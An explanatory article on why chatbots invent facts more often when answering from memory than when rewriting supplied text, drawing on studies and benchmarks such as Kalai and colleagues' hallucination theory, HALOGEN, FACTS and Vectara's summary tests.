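# Why chatbots invent facts when answering questions but do well at rewriting text the user supplies

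## What is the difference between answering from memory and rewriting supplied text?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs trained to predict text piece by piece. People use the same model to answer factual questions from memory and to rewrite text they supply. The model confidently invents facts more often when answering questions, mostly because it has to produce the content from what it retained from training, whereas a user who asks for a rewrite has already supplied the content.

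*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that is easy to check. On 9 May 2025, the team asked three chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. None of the chatbots searched the web. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. The chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007.

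All three titles are wrong, and so are all three years. Kalai (2001) called the thesis *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* and dated it May 2001, at Carnegie Mellon. ChatGPT's answer is the most instructive because it comes close. It has the right university, it misses the year by one, and the invented title shares "online" and "machine learning" with the real one. Someone who half remembered the thesis might well accept it. (In a blog post about the paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a single chatbot gives all three answers. The paper itself lists three chatbots.)

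Newer models made the same kind of error. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. All three answered incorrectly, giving a statistical bandwidth, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme. The test appears in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the argument.

Now suppose that a user pastes in a short biography of Kalai and asks for bullet points. The biography could come from the opening pages of his thesis, which give his 2001 PhD in computer science at Carnegie Mellon, his adviser Avrim Blum, the full title, chapters on investment strategies and search trees, and a planned move to MIT to work with Santosh Vempala. One of the bullets needs the thesis title. The same model that failed when asked the question without the biography should have little trouble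 here, because it can copy the title from the pasted text.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a whole common word and sometimes part of one. The splits may not be where a person would divide a word. Kalai and colleagues give the example of DEEPSEEK, split into D/EEP/SEE/K. The model computes a probability for every token it could write next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply is finished.

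Randomness is one reason a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Kalai's team asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (LLM is short for large language model), write the process as a product of probabilities, one for each token. Spelled out, it looks like this:

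$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $y$ is the whole reply, and $y_1$, $y_2$ and so on up to $y_T$ are its tokens in order. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The prompt, $x$, is all the text the model receives for a reply, including the user's request, attached documents and search results. The parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers set by training, about 600 billion in DeepSeek-V3, that store what the model has learned.

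The formula is the ordinary rule for multiplying probabilities, but it shows where a fact in a reply can come from. Only $\theta$ and $x$ exist before the reply begins. The model generates each token of the reply, so whatever the earlier tokens contain came from the parameters or the prompt, and partly from chance. Those tokens also constrain what follows. Once ChatGPT had written "Boosting" as the first word of the dissertation title, the remaining words had to complete a sensible title starting with that word.

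The parameters don't store facts as separate entries, so nobody can open DeepSeek-V3 and find an entry for Kalai's thesis, right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues remark that a neural network, the kind of program that underlies these models, stores publication titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training data would. "Answering from memory" loosely means producing text from the parameters.

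Developers set the parameters in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, one token at a time, and gains most of its knowledge of language and the world. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe the result as a completion machine, which continues text but does not necessarily do what a user wants. The second stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant. Developers typically train it on pairs of instructions and good responses. They then train a second model to score replies, using human judgements of which reply is better, and adjust the first model to earn high scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that this training, and the tests developers use to compare models, reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

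### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers call the invented dissertation titles hallucinations. The term comes from psychology, but the resemblance to human hallucination is loose at best. In a language model, a hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or that the supplied text does not support. The definition has two parts because a reply can be checked against the facts or against the supplied text.

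Factuality is whether a statement is true of the world. Huang and colleagues give the example of a reply that wrongly credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. Faithfulness is whether an output says only what the supplied text supports and keeps what matters in it. Their example of a faithfulness failure is a summary that places the origin of the Nile in the "mountain ranges of central Africa", when the supplied paragraph places it in the Great Lakes region of central Africa.

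A reply can be true but unfaithful to the supplied text, or faithful but false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, describes a document that puts the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. When the user asks where the games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful. In the dissertation example, if the pasted biography gave the year of the thesis as 2002 instead of 2001, a faithful set of bullet points would repeat the biographer's mistake. A model that silently corrected the year would be more factual but less faithful. An editor might welcome that correction, but a lawyer who needs an exact record would not.

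A closed-book question is one the model must answer from its parameters, with no document or search. There is no supplied text for the answer to be faithful to, so only factuality applies, and the user has to find an outside source to check it. In a supplied-text task, such as proofreading or summarising, the content is in the prompt. The user can check faithfulness by comparing the output with the original, which is a practical advantage even when the error rates are similar.

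Many papers use an older pair of labels, intrinsic and extrinsic, but the definitions vary between papers. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They called an error intrinsic if the summary misrepresented material from the article, and extrinsic if it added something the article did not contain. One article covered a London mayoral contest without giving the year of the election, and a model's summary added "2016". The year was correct, but by their definition it was still an extrinsic hallucination.

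Bang and colleagues define the terms differently. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input, which includes unsupported additions, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data. The same "2016" would therefore count as intrinsic. They do not count a false answer as a hallucination if it matches outdated training data, as when a model whose training data end in 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place. This distinction is useful to developers, who need to separate errors in how a model uses its training data from errors caused by old data, but it is less useful to the person who asked, who gets a wrong answer either way.

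*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some authors judge "factuality" against the source text, which makes it the same as faithfulness. The survey itself judges factuality against facts about the world and faithfulness against the source, which is the more useful convention for comparing answers from memory with rewrites of supplied text.

### From reformatting to recall

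Most requests fall somewhere between the bare question about Kalai's thesis and the bullet points. The table lists common tasks by how much of their content must come from the parameters, from least to most. In every task except the last, the user has pasted in the biography.

| Task | What the prompt supplies | What the parameters must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Changing format | All the facts and nearly all the words | The conventions of a list or table |
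| Proofreading | All the facts and most of the words | Spelling, grammar and usage |
| Paraphrasing | All the facts | New wording with the same meaning |
| Summarising | More facts than the reply needs | Wording, and a sense of what matters |
| Answering from a document | The answer, if the document contains it | Interpretation of question and passage |
| Expanding a draft | A starting point | New sentences, and often new facts |
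| Answering with no source | The question alone | The whole answer |

The model uses its parameters in every row of the table, because without them it could not spell or recognise a sentence. The share of *facts* that must come from the parameters increases down the table, although this ordering leaves out some complications.

Proofreading ranks near the top, but it can still change facts. The thesis title contains "On-line" with a hyphen, as was common in 2001. A model proofreading the biography might change this to "Online", which follows modern usage but makes the title incorrect.

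A summary can draw on outside knowledge as well as the supplied text. The journalists who wrote the BBC's one-sentence summaries often added true details that were not in the article. Maynez and colleagues report no consensus on whether a summary may do this, but they accept additions that are true and improve the summary.

Of the tasks in the table, answering from a document most easily turns into answering from memory. The biography says who supervised the thesis, but not what grade Kalai got in a particular course. If the user asks for the grade, the model can abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know, or it can produce a grade from its parameters. If it produces a grade, the user has asked a closed-book question without noticing, and the attached document makes the answer look better supported than it is. Expanding a draft has a similar problem. Three bullet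 points do not contain a page of facts, so the extra length has to be either padding or new material.

The order also doesn't rank the tasks by reliability. Closed-book answers are often right. Kalai and colleagues note that large models rarely make mistakes about facts that many texts repeat, such as the title of Einstein's dissertation. Models also fail at supplied-text tasks, sometimes simple ones. When the same team asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1 in ten separate trials. The word was in the prompt, but the model receives text as tokens that don't show the individual letters, which makes the letters hard to count.

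A single request can also span several rows. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to "tidy this paragraph and add a reference", and the paragraph describes Kalai's work on investment strategies but gives no publication details. Tidying is a supplied-text task, and the user can compare the old and new versions line by line. Adding the reference resembles the dissertation question, because the paragraph may name the author, but the title, year and publisher must come from the parameters unless the chatbot runs a search. Kalai and colleagues identify references to books and articles as a prominent source of hallucinations.

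Nothing in the finished paragraph shows that the reference came from the model's memory, because it is written as fluently as the corrected sentences around it. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) distinguishes output backed by supplied evidence from output based only on what the model learned in training. In Hintsanen's account, both are necessary, but a system fails when it presents the second kind as the first. In the editing example, the user can avoid the problem by pasting in the publication details along with the paragraph, so that the model only has to format the reference.

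## How large is the difference when both kinds of task are tested?

The cleanest way to measure the difference is to ask a model the same question twice, once alone and once with a passage that contains the answer. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (Hu, Wang and Zhou, 2026) did this with 98 questions in Spanish about Mexican financial regulation, on matters such as statutory deadlines and monetary thresholds. With the passage in the prompt, eleven models answered 97% to 100% of the questions correctly. The team retested ten of them without the passage, and they answered 16% to 36% correctly. Each model's score fell by between 63 and 81 percentage points, and none of the ten missed a question with the passage but got it right without it.

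The figures measure how many correct answers a passage adds, which is related to how often a chatbot invents facts but is not the same. The prompt allowed the models to say that they did not know, so the questions they failed to answer correctly without the passage are some mixture of abstentions and errors.

The 98 questions are those left after a check of the test itself. A search program had found related text for 135 questions, and models were scoring in the mid-80s on them. Hu and colleagues then had AI agents check whether each text contained every fact the answer needed, and in 35 cases it did not. Two of the models had failed the same 16 questions, and all 16 failures turned out to be due to faults in the test: in 13 the text lacked the answer, in one the official answer was out of date, and the other two questions were badly constructed. A reader who trusted the original scores would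 have concluded that models misread about one passage in seven.

Language models also graded the answers, and no human expert has verified the questions or the grades. The passages were short, with a median of about 5,600 characters per question. Still, grading errors would have to be very common to produce a 63-point gap.

The models differed much more in what they could recall than in how well they could read. On the 98 questions with a complete passage, the best model answered only three more correctly than the worst. On another 56 questions, for which the search had found no text, accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 89.3%.

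*OKBench* (2025), a system that generates question sets automatically, gives similar results for open models. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, answered 16% of questions correctly from memory and 90% when given the passage containing the answer. Google's Gemma-3-27B rose from 17% to 90%. Gemma-3-1B, with about a billion parameters, reached 70% with the passage, more than four times the 70-billion-parameter model's score from memory. When the passage was supplied, increasing model size beyond 3 or 4 billion parameters didn't improve scores much.

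A question set generated on demand may contain facts newer than a model's training data, which the model could not have learned. *NanoKnow* (2026) reduces this problem by testing small open models called nanochat with passages from their own pretraining data that contain the answers. Adding the passage to the prompt still multiplied accuracy on one standard question set by 2.4 for the smallest models and 1.9 for the largest. On a second set, the factors were 4.4 and 2.6. The larger models gained less because they already had more of the answers in their parameters.

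These experiments strongly support the popular claim, but mostly for facts that are hard for models to recall. A question about the capital of France would show almost no gap, because a model gets it right with or without a supplied passage. The experiments also test the easiest kind of supplied-text task, where the model has to find one fact in a short passage and repeat it.

### Counting errors by statement or by reply

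*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on nine tasks, some with supplied text and some without. The researchers split each reply into small statements and checked every one. For summaries and simplified texts, they used a language model to compare the statements with the original. For biographies, they used an existing fact-checking program, and for scientific references, they looked up the titles in Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers. The table shows the share of statements that failed these checks for three of the models.

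| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a news article | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Simplifying a text | 6% | 5% | 8% |
| Writing a biography from memory | 17% | 13% | 35% |
| Giving references from memory | 62% | 33% | 56% |

All three models had much higher error rates when writing from memory. GPT-4 got about four times as many statements wrong in biographies as in summaries. These are old models, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a chatbot would do today. The comparison between rows is more useful than any single rate.

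The bottom row probably exaggerates the problem of invented references. Ravichander and colleagues asked for papers supporting false claims, such as that chloroquine cures coronavirus, so the right reply was to decline. GPT-4 supplied references 48% of the time. Few real papers support a false claim, so a model that tries to comply would probably invent more references than it would for an ordinary request.

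This kind of count also favours summaries because it excludes omissions, so a summary that left out the article's main point could still score perfectly. The team examined 100 faulty statements from the better summarisers and found that most misreported something in the article, while a minority added outside facts.

The difference looks much bigger if one counts replies instead of statements. Suppose that a share $h$ of a model's statements are wrong, that a reply contains $n$ statements, and that the errors are independent of one another. Then

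$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1-h)^n$$

The error rate per statement, $h$, is 0.03 for GPT-4's summaries and 0.13 for its biographies. If each reply contains ten statements and errors occur independently, 26% of the summaries and 75% of the biographies have at least one error, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 49 when replies are counted instead of statements. In practice errors tend to cluster in the same replies, which would lower both percentages, but a hallucination rate still depends on the unit counted. For a lawyer who needs a summary with no errors, the rate per reply is the relevant one.

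*HALOGEN* also has results that don't fit a simple division between memory and supplied text. GPT-4 had an error rate of 86% on a set of yes-or-no problems, including whether a given number is prime and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The number was in the prompt, just as the word DEEPSEEK was in the prompt when DeepSeek-V3 miscounted its Ds. Supplying the material doesn't help a model much if the task requires a calculation that the model does badly. Also, every number in the set was prime and no flight route existed, so a model that usually answered that numbers weren't prime and that routes did exist would fail nearly all of it.

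### What the FACTS scores appear to show

The best-known scores for both kinds of task, which Google released in December 2025, give less support to the popular claim. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) describes the benchmark's four parts, which cover closed-book questions, supplied documents, images and web search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 15 models.

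The closed-book part, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions whose short answers appear in Wikipedia. One asks who played harmonica on the theme song of the American television series *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). The document part, FACTS Grounding, gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. In one example, the user wants a summary of three kinds of complications from a study of pregnancy after the age of 40. In others, the user wants the model to answer a question or rewrite the document.

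The table shows six of the models. The first and last columns give the scores that Cheng and colleagues use for their ranking. The middle two split the closed-book questions that a model did not get right into wrong answers and abstentions. The wrong-answer figures are what remains after subtracting correct answers and abstentions, so they may include a few replies that the grader could not classify.

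| Model | Closed-book: right | Closed-book: abstained | Closed-book: wrong | Document tasks: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22% | 69.0% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 1.9% | 41% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 13.3% | 31% | 69.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 14.0% | 55% | 62.1% |
| o4-mini | 20.5% | 10.5% | 69% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16% | 58.3% |

Eleven of the 15 models scored higher on documents than on closed-book questions. The difference was more than 30 points for Claude 4.5 Opus and about 14 for GPT-5. The other four models scored higher on closed-book questions, including Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best overall score. The most unusual result was from OpenAI's o3, which slightly beat GPT-5 on closed-book questions but passed only about half as many document tasks. The score alone doesn't show whether o3 added outside facts, misread the documents or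 answered too vaguely.

Later results still don't show the expected advantage for working from a document. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that by March 2026 the best closed-book score was 78.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and the best document score was 76.2% (GPT-5.2). Read naively, these figures would mean that the best chatbots are now slightly more reliable from memory than with a document.

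### Why subtracting one score from the other is misleading

That reading would be a mistake, partly because of how Cheng and colleagues chose the closed-book questions. They started with questions that many users had shown an interest in and picked those on the least common topics. They then put the questions to five open models without search and kept only those that all five got wrong. They wanted the test to stay difficult for new models. A score of 55.8% therefore means GPT-5 correctly answered more than half of the questions that five other strong models had all got wrong.

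A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the filter threw out four questions in every five, and that GPT-5 would have answered 95% of the discarded ones. Its accuracy on the original set would have been

$$0.2 \times 55.8\% + 0.8 \times 95\% \approx 87\%$$

The 87% figure rests on two invented assumptions, so it isn't a reliable estimate of GPT-5's accuracy on ordinary questions. But the filter can only have lowered scores on the questions, and the document tasks had no such filter. The people who wrote the document requests had instructions to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or creative writing. Since selection made the questions harder and the document tasks easier, the gap on everyday requests could be smaller than the table shows for GPT-5 or Claude.

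The unit of scoring has the opposite effect. A closed-book answer contains one fact, which the model either gets right or doesn't. A reply about a document can run to many sentences, and it fails if any informative claim is unsupported or if the reply is accurate but unhelpful. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the main reasons for a fall in revenue and is told only that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue".

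The formula for errors per reply can be used to estimate the size of this effect. If GPT-5's document replies contained 30 statements each, and every failure came from an unsupported statement, an error rate of just 1.2% per statement would produce its score of 69.6%. About the same rate would produce Gemini 3 Pro's 69.0%. On closed-book questions, Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer 22% of the time. So Gemini 3 Pro, which seemed to contradict the popular claim, would make far more errors per statement from memory than from documents. The figure of 30 is an assumption, but the conclusion also holds with five statements per reply, where the error rate would be roughly 7% from documents and 22% from memory.

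Accuracy also doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, the distinction that matters most to someone worried about invented facts. GPT-5 mini and o4-mini had similarly low accuracy on closed-book questions, at 16.0% and 20.5%. But GPT-5 mini abstained on two-thirds of the questions and got 16% wrong, the lowest share among the 15 models. o4-mini got 69% wrong, more than four times as many, despite its higher accuracy.

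Two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether each document reply passes, and the score is the average of their verdicts. Cheng and colleagues compared the two judges with human ratings of 320 replies. GPT-5 passed 73% of the replies that people had rated as supported by the document, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 83%. The other figures in the comparison imply that GPT-5 also passed about a third of the replies that people had rated as unsupported, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about half. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out, but the judges would still have given this set of replies a score of about 70%, compared with 79% from the human ratings. Published document scores may be several points too low for the same reason, although the error may not be the same for every model.

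Changing the judges can move a score as much as changing the task does. The current version uses the same document requests that Google DeepMind (2024) released a year earlier, when the highest score was 83.6%. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8% on the first version, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects results. With the new judges and a revised judging prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%. The preview and the finished model may differ a little, but the drop of nearly 14 points is as large as the gap between GPT-5's closed-book and document scores.

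Google's models may have an advantage in the closed-book part, because Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the provisional answers and also grades the replies. Human annotators checked those answers. Cheng and colleagues also found that a mixed panel of graders from three companies produced the same ranking, so any advantage from the grading is probably small.

### How summarising improved after 2020

The popular claim that chatbots do well with supplied text would have seemed odd to researchers a few years ago. Early work on detecting hallucinations dealt mainly with tasks of this kind. Summarising was the standard example, and models were very bad at it. Maynez and colleagues had people check one-sentence summaries that four models wrote for 500 BBC articles. Depending on the model, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as unsupported by the article.

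The journalists' own summaries did no better, at 77%, mostly because of the background details they added. The models had trained on about 204,000 pairs of article and summary, so they learned to add details too. But they lacked the journalists' knowledge of the events, and more than 90% of the details they added were false. Only 35% of the summaries from the best of the four models were faithful to the article or otherwise true.

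Current chatbots are general assistants, so a user can tell them to leave out anything that is not in the text. Vectara, a company that sells software for searching documents and detecting hallucinations, tests how well they comply. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles, on subjects including law, medicine, sport and technology, and asks for a summary of each that is no longer than a fifth of the original. The prompt forbids inference and the use of outside knowledge. A detection program scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate but reports them separately, because a model's rate could look better if it refused the difficult articles.

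When Vectara introduced this set of articles in November 2025, the lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was 13.6%. These rates were much higher than on Vectara's previous set of 1,000 articles, where the leading models had become hard to tell apart. The new articles are longer, up to 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. Models made more errors on the complex articles, and the rate generally rose with length.

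The error rate is about three-quarters in Maynez and colleagues' tests and about a tenth in Vectara's, and both give one verdict per summary. The improvement is surely real, but part of it comes from the task. The BBC models learned from examples full of added background, whereas Vectara tells models not to add any. People also marked the BBC summaries word by word, while a program judges Vectara's. That program has weaknesses too. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara's researchers acknowledge the limits of current detection methods and propose a replacement, a language model that works from examples of hallucinations that people have labelled.

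A low rate on Vectara's test also doesn't mean that a model knows a lot. Gemini 3 Pro had the best closed-book score of the 15 models in the FACTS results, but its 13.6% rate on Vectara's summary test left it outside the top 25. A ranking based on trivia questions would be little help to someone choosing a chatbot to condense reports.

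## Why do models learn grammar and style but not every fact?

The three dissertation titles that chatbots invented for Kalai had no spelling mistakes, and all sounded like computer science. Spelling and style follow patterns that recur across millions of texts, so a model can learn them from some texts and apply them to others. No pattern links a person's name to the title of their thesis, so a model that hasn't retained the title from training has to guess.

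Kalai and colleagues turned this difference into a mathematical argument about how often a model must make mistakes after pretraining, even if everything in its training text is true. The argument applies to any program that learns to imitate how often different texts occur, whether or not it writes one token at a time. Needing a date after having written "Adam Kalai was born on" doesn't by itself explain why a model hallucinates, because people also produce one word at a time.

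### Telling valid statements from errors

The argument compares writing with the seemingly easier job of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A sorter that has seen enough English can reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?" even if it has never seen that sentence. But learning that "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is valid and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is an error would not help it judge statements about anyone else's birthday.

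Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors, with $|V|$ and $|E|$ for the number of statements in each. Half of the test statements come from real text, which the theory assumes to be valid, and half are errors picked at random. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and an error otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the test that this rule labels wrongly, and $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, then

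$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration error. If both terms are close to zero, a model that mislabels 10% of the test makes errors in at least about 20% of what it writes.

An example shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose the rule labels 5% of the possible errors as valid. Each of these has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up at least 5% of the model's output. Suppose the rule also rejects valid statements that account for 15% of real text, because the model gives each of them a low probability. If the model is calibrated, about 15% of its output also falls below the cutoff. The rejected valid statements can't account for much of that 15%, since there are few of them and each is improbable, so nearly all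 of it is errors. The two shares add up to 20%, which is twice the error rate on the sorting test, because that rate is their average, 10%.

Calibration usually means the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Here $\delta$ is a narrower measure, the difference between how often all the statements that the model rates above the cutoff, taken together, occur in its output and in real text. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small because its goal is to give real text as high a probability as possible. If $\delta$ were large, scaling the probabilities of all those statements up or down together would bring the model closer to that goal.

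To learn a pattern, a model must also be capable of representing it. The dominant language models of the 1980s and 1990s were trigram models, which predicted each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues give two sentences for such a model to finish, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the model can use only "out of" to predict the next word, so it must get at least half of such endings wrong, however much text it is trained on. Modern models learn grammar because the text contains grammatical patterns and they can use enough of each sentence to find them.

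### Birthdays and facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific result for facts with no pattern. They assume each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers, and that the answer to one question gives no clue to any other. Birthdays nearly fit these assumptions. The training text may also include replies such as "I don't know" in place of an answer.

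The key quantity is the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, which is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, $N$. A singleton is a question answered exactly once in the training data. Suppose that out of ten training examples, five state Einstein's birthday, three state Marie Curie's, and two each state the birthday of a different person known only from an obituary. The last two are singletons, so the rate is 20%, even though half of the four people's birthdays appear only once.

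Singletons can be used to estimate how much is missing from the data. The mathematician Alan Turing found that the share of a sample that appears only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are singletons, about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the data never gave. A model that imitates the source will state birthdays for those people as often as the source does, and it will almost always be wrong. A model could memorise every singleton and still make errors at this rate, so the theorem doesn't imply that it gets the singletons themselves wrong.

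The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of wrong answers to each question, or the smallest such number if it varies. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, leaving out 29 February, so $2/|E|$ is only about 0.5%. The next term allows for chance in which facts reach the training data, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The last term is the calibration term again.

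Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can have an error rate almost as low as the lower bound. The table gives both limits for a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model ($\delta = 0$).

| Training examples | Allowance for luck | Error rate is at least | Best possible rate is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | no useful limit | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
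| 1 billion | 0.5% | 18.9% | 20.0% |

With a million examples, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7%, minus $\delta$ if the model is not perfectly calibrated. With a billion, the guaranteed minimum rises to about 19%. It rises because a larger sample makes the singleton rate, which stays at 20% in every row, a more precise estimate of what is missing, not because more data make a model worse. In practice, extra data might lower the singleton rate by repeating known birthdays, or raise it by adding obscure people.

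A model that replied "I don't know" to every birthday question would make no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model is badly calibrated in the sense used here. If 5% of the replies in the training data were "I don't know" and 100% of the model's were, $\delta$ would be 95% and the lower bound would fall below zero.

### How well the theory fits small models

The theorem assumes, for simplicity, that the training text contains no falsehoods, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that people ask about things as often as the training data mention them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail, so the lower bound on errors should still hold.

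The assumption that facts are arbitrary holds less well, because many facts are partly predictable. ChatGPT's invented thesis title came close to the real one, presumably because Kalai's field makes some of the words likely. A model that can guess such facts better than chance may make fewer errors than the minimum the theorem sets for birthdays. The theorem also describes models just after pretraining, but chatbots then go through post-training, which can change how often they guess.

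In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested an earlier version of the theorem that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. They started with models that choose each item by looking only at the one before it, which makes them even simpler than trigram models. Each model trained on 10,000 statements that listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Miao and Kearns repeated some statements more than others to vary the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%.

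Hallucination rose with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts, but only half as steeply as it would in a perfectly calibrated model. The models became less calibrated as more facts appeared only once, which lowers the bound. Reading a 20% singleton rate as a 20% hallucination rate would have overestimated these models' errors by about a factor of two. Miao and Kearns don't treat the bound as a formula for predicting error rates, because the coefficients varied too much between models and datasets.

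The calibration term implies that making a model less calibrated could make it hallucinate less. To test this, Miao and Kearns trained small language models on invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. Near the end of training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times, which made the models overconfident about those people. In one of the models, T5, the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

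The same treatment made hallucination worse in two versions of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating the biographies at the start of training reduced hallucination in GPT-2 by only 8% to 10%. The experiment supports the idea that calibration matters, but the 40% figure is a poor guide to what developers could achieve with a large chatbot. The test also isn't entirely independent. The paper's listed reviewers are "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala.

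### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, the calibrated models that pretraining produces, so the theorem does not mean that chatbots will always hallucinate. They disagree with Xu and colleagues (2024), among others, who have argued that hallucinations are inevitable. As a counterexample, they describe a simple program that could avoid hallucinations. It answers questions from a database, which includes the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

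Some of the disagreement is about what "inevitable" means. In one version of the claim, computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot work out, shows that every language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design and training data. Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that result but argue that it can't explain the errors people see in practice. Users may almost never enter any of those inputs, even though there are infinitely many. For example, there are infinitely many possible prompts longer than a billion words, and nobody types them. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination negligible.

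In practice, "sufficient" may be a hard standard to meet. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, it would presumably require training text that covers nearly everyone users ask about. No such text exists for the private lives of most people, and new facts appear every day.

Abstention is the more practical solution. In OpenAI's summary of the argument, Kalai and colleagues accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no available answer, but they point out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Abstaining can make a model less useful, though, and few people would want the program with the database and the calculator as an assistant, even though it never hallucinates. Other theorists, whom Kalai and colleagues cite, have proved a related trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some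 invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

These positions are compatible. A base model that imitates its training text will hallucinate about facts the text doesn't supply, but a developer can reduce those hallucinations by supplying the facts or getting the model to abstain. None of the theorems shows how much abstention users would tolerate.

### Rare facts in larger models

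Researchers had noticed that models make more errors on rare facts before they had a theorem for it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about the poet Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

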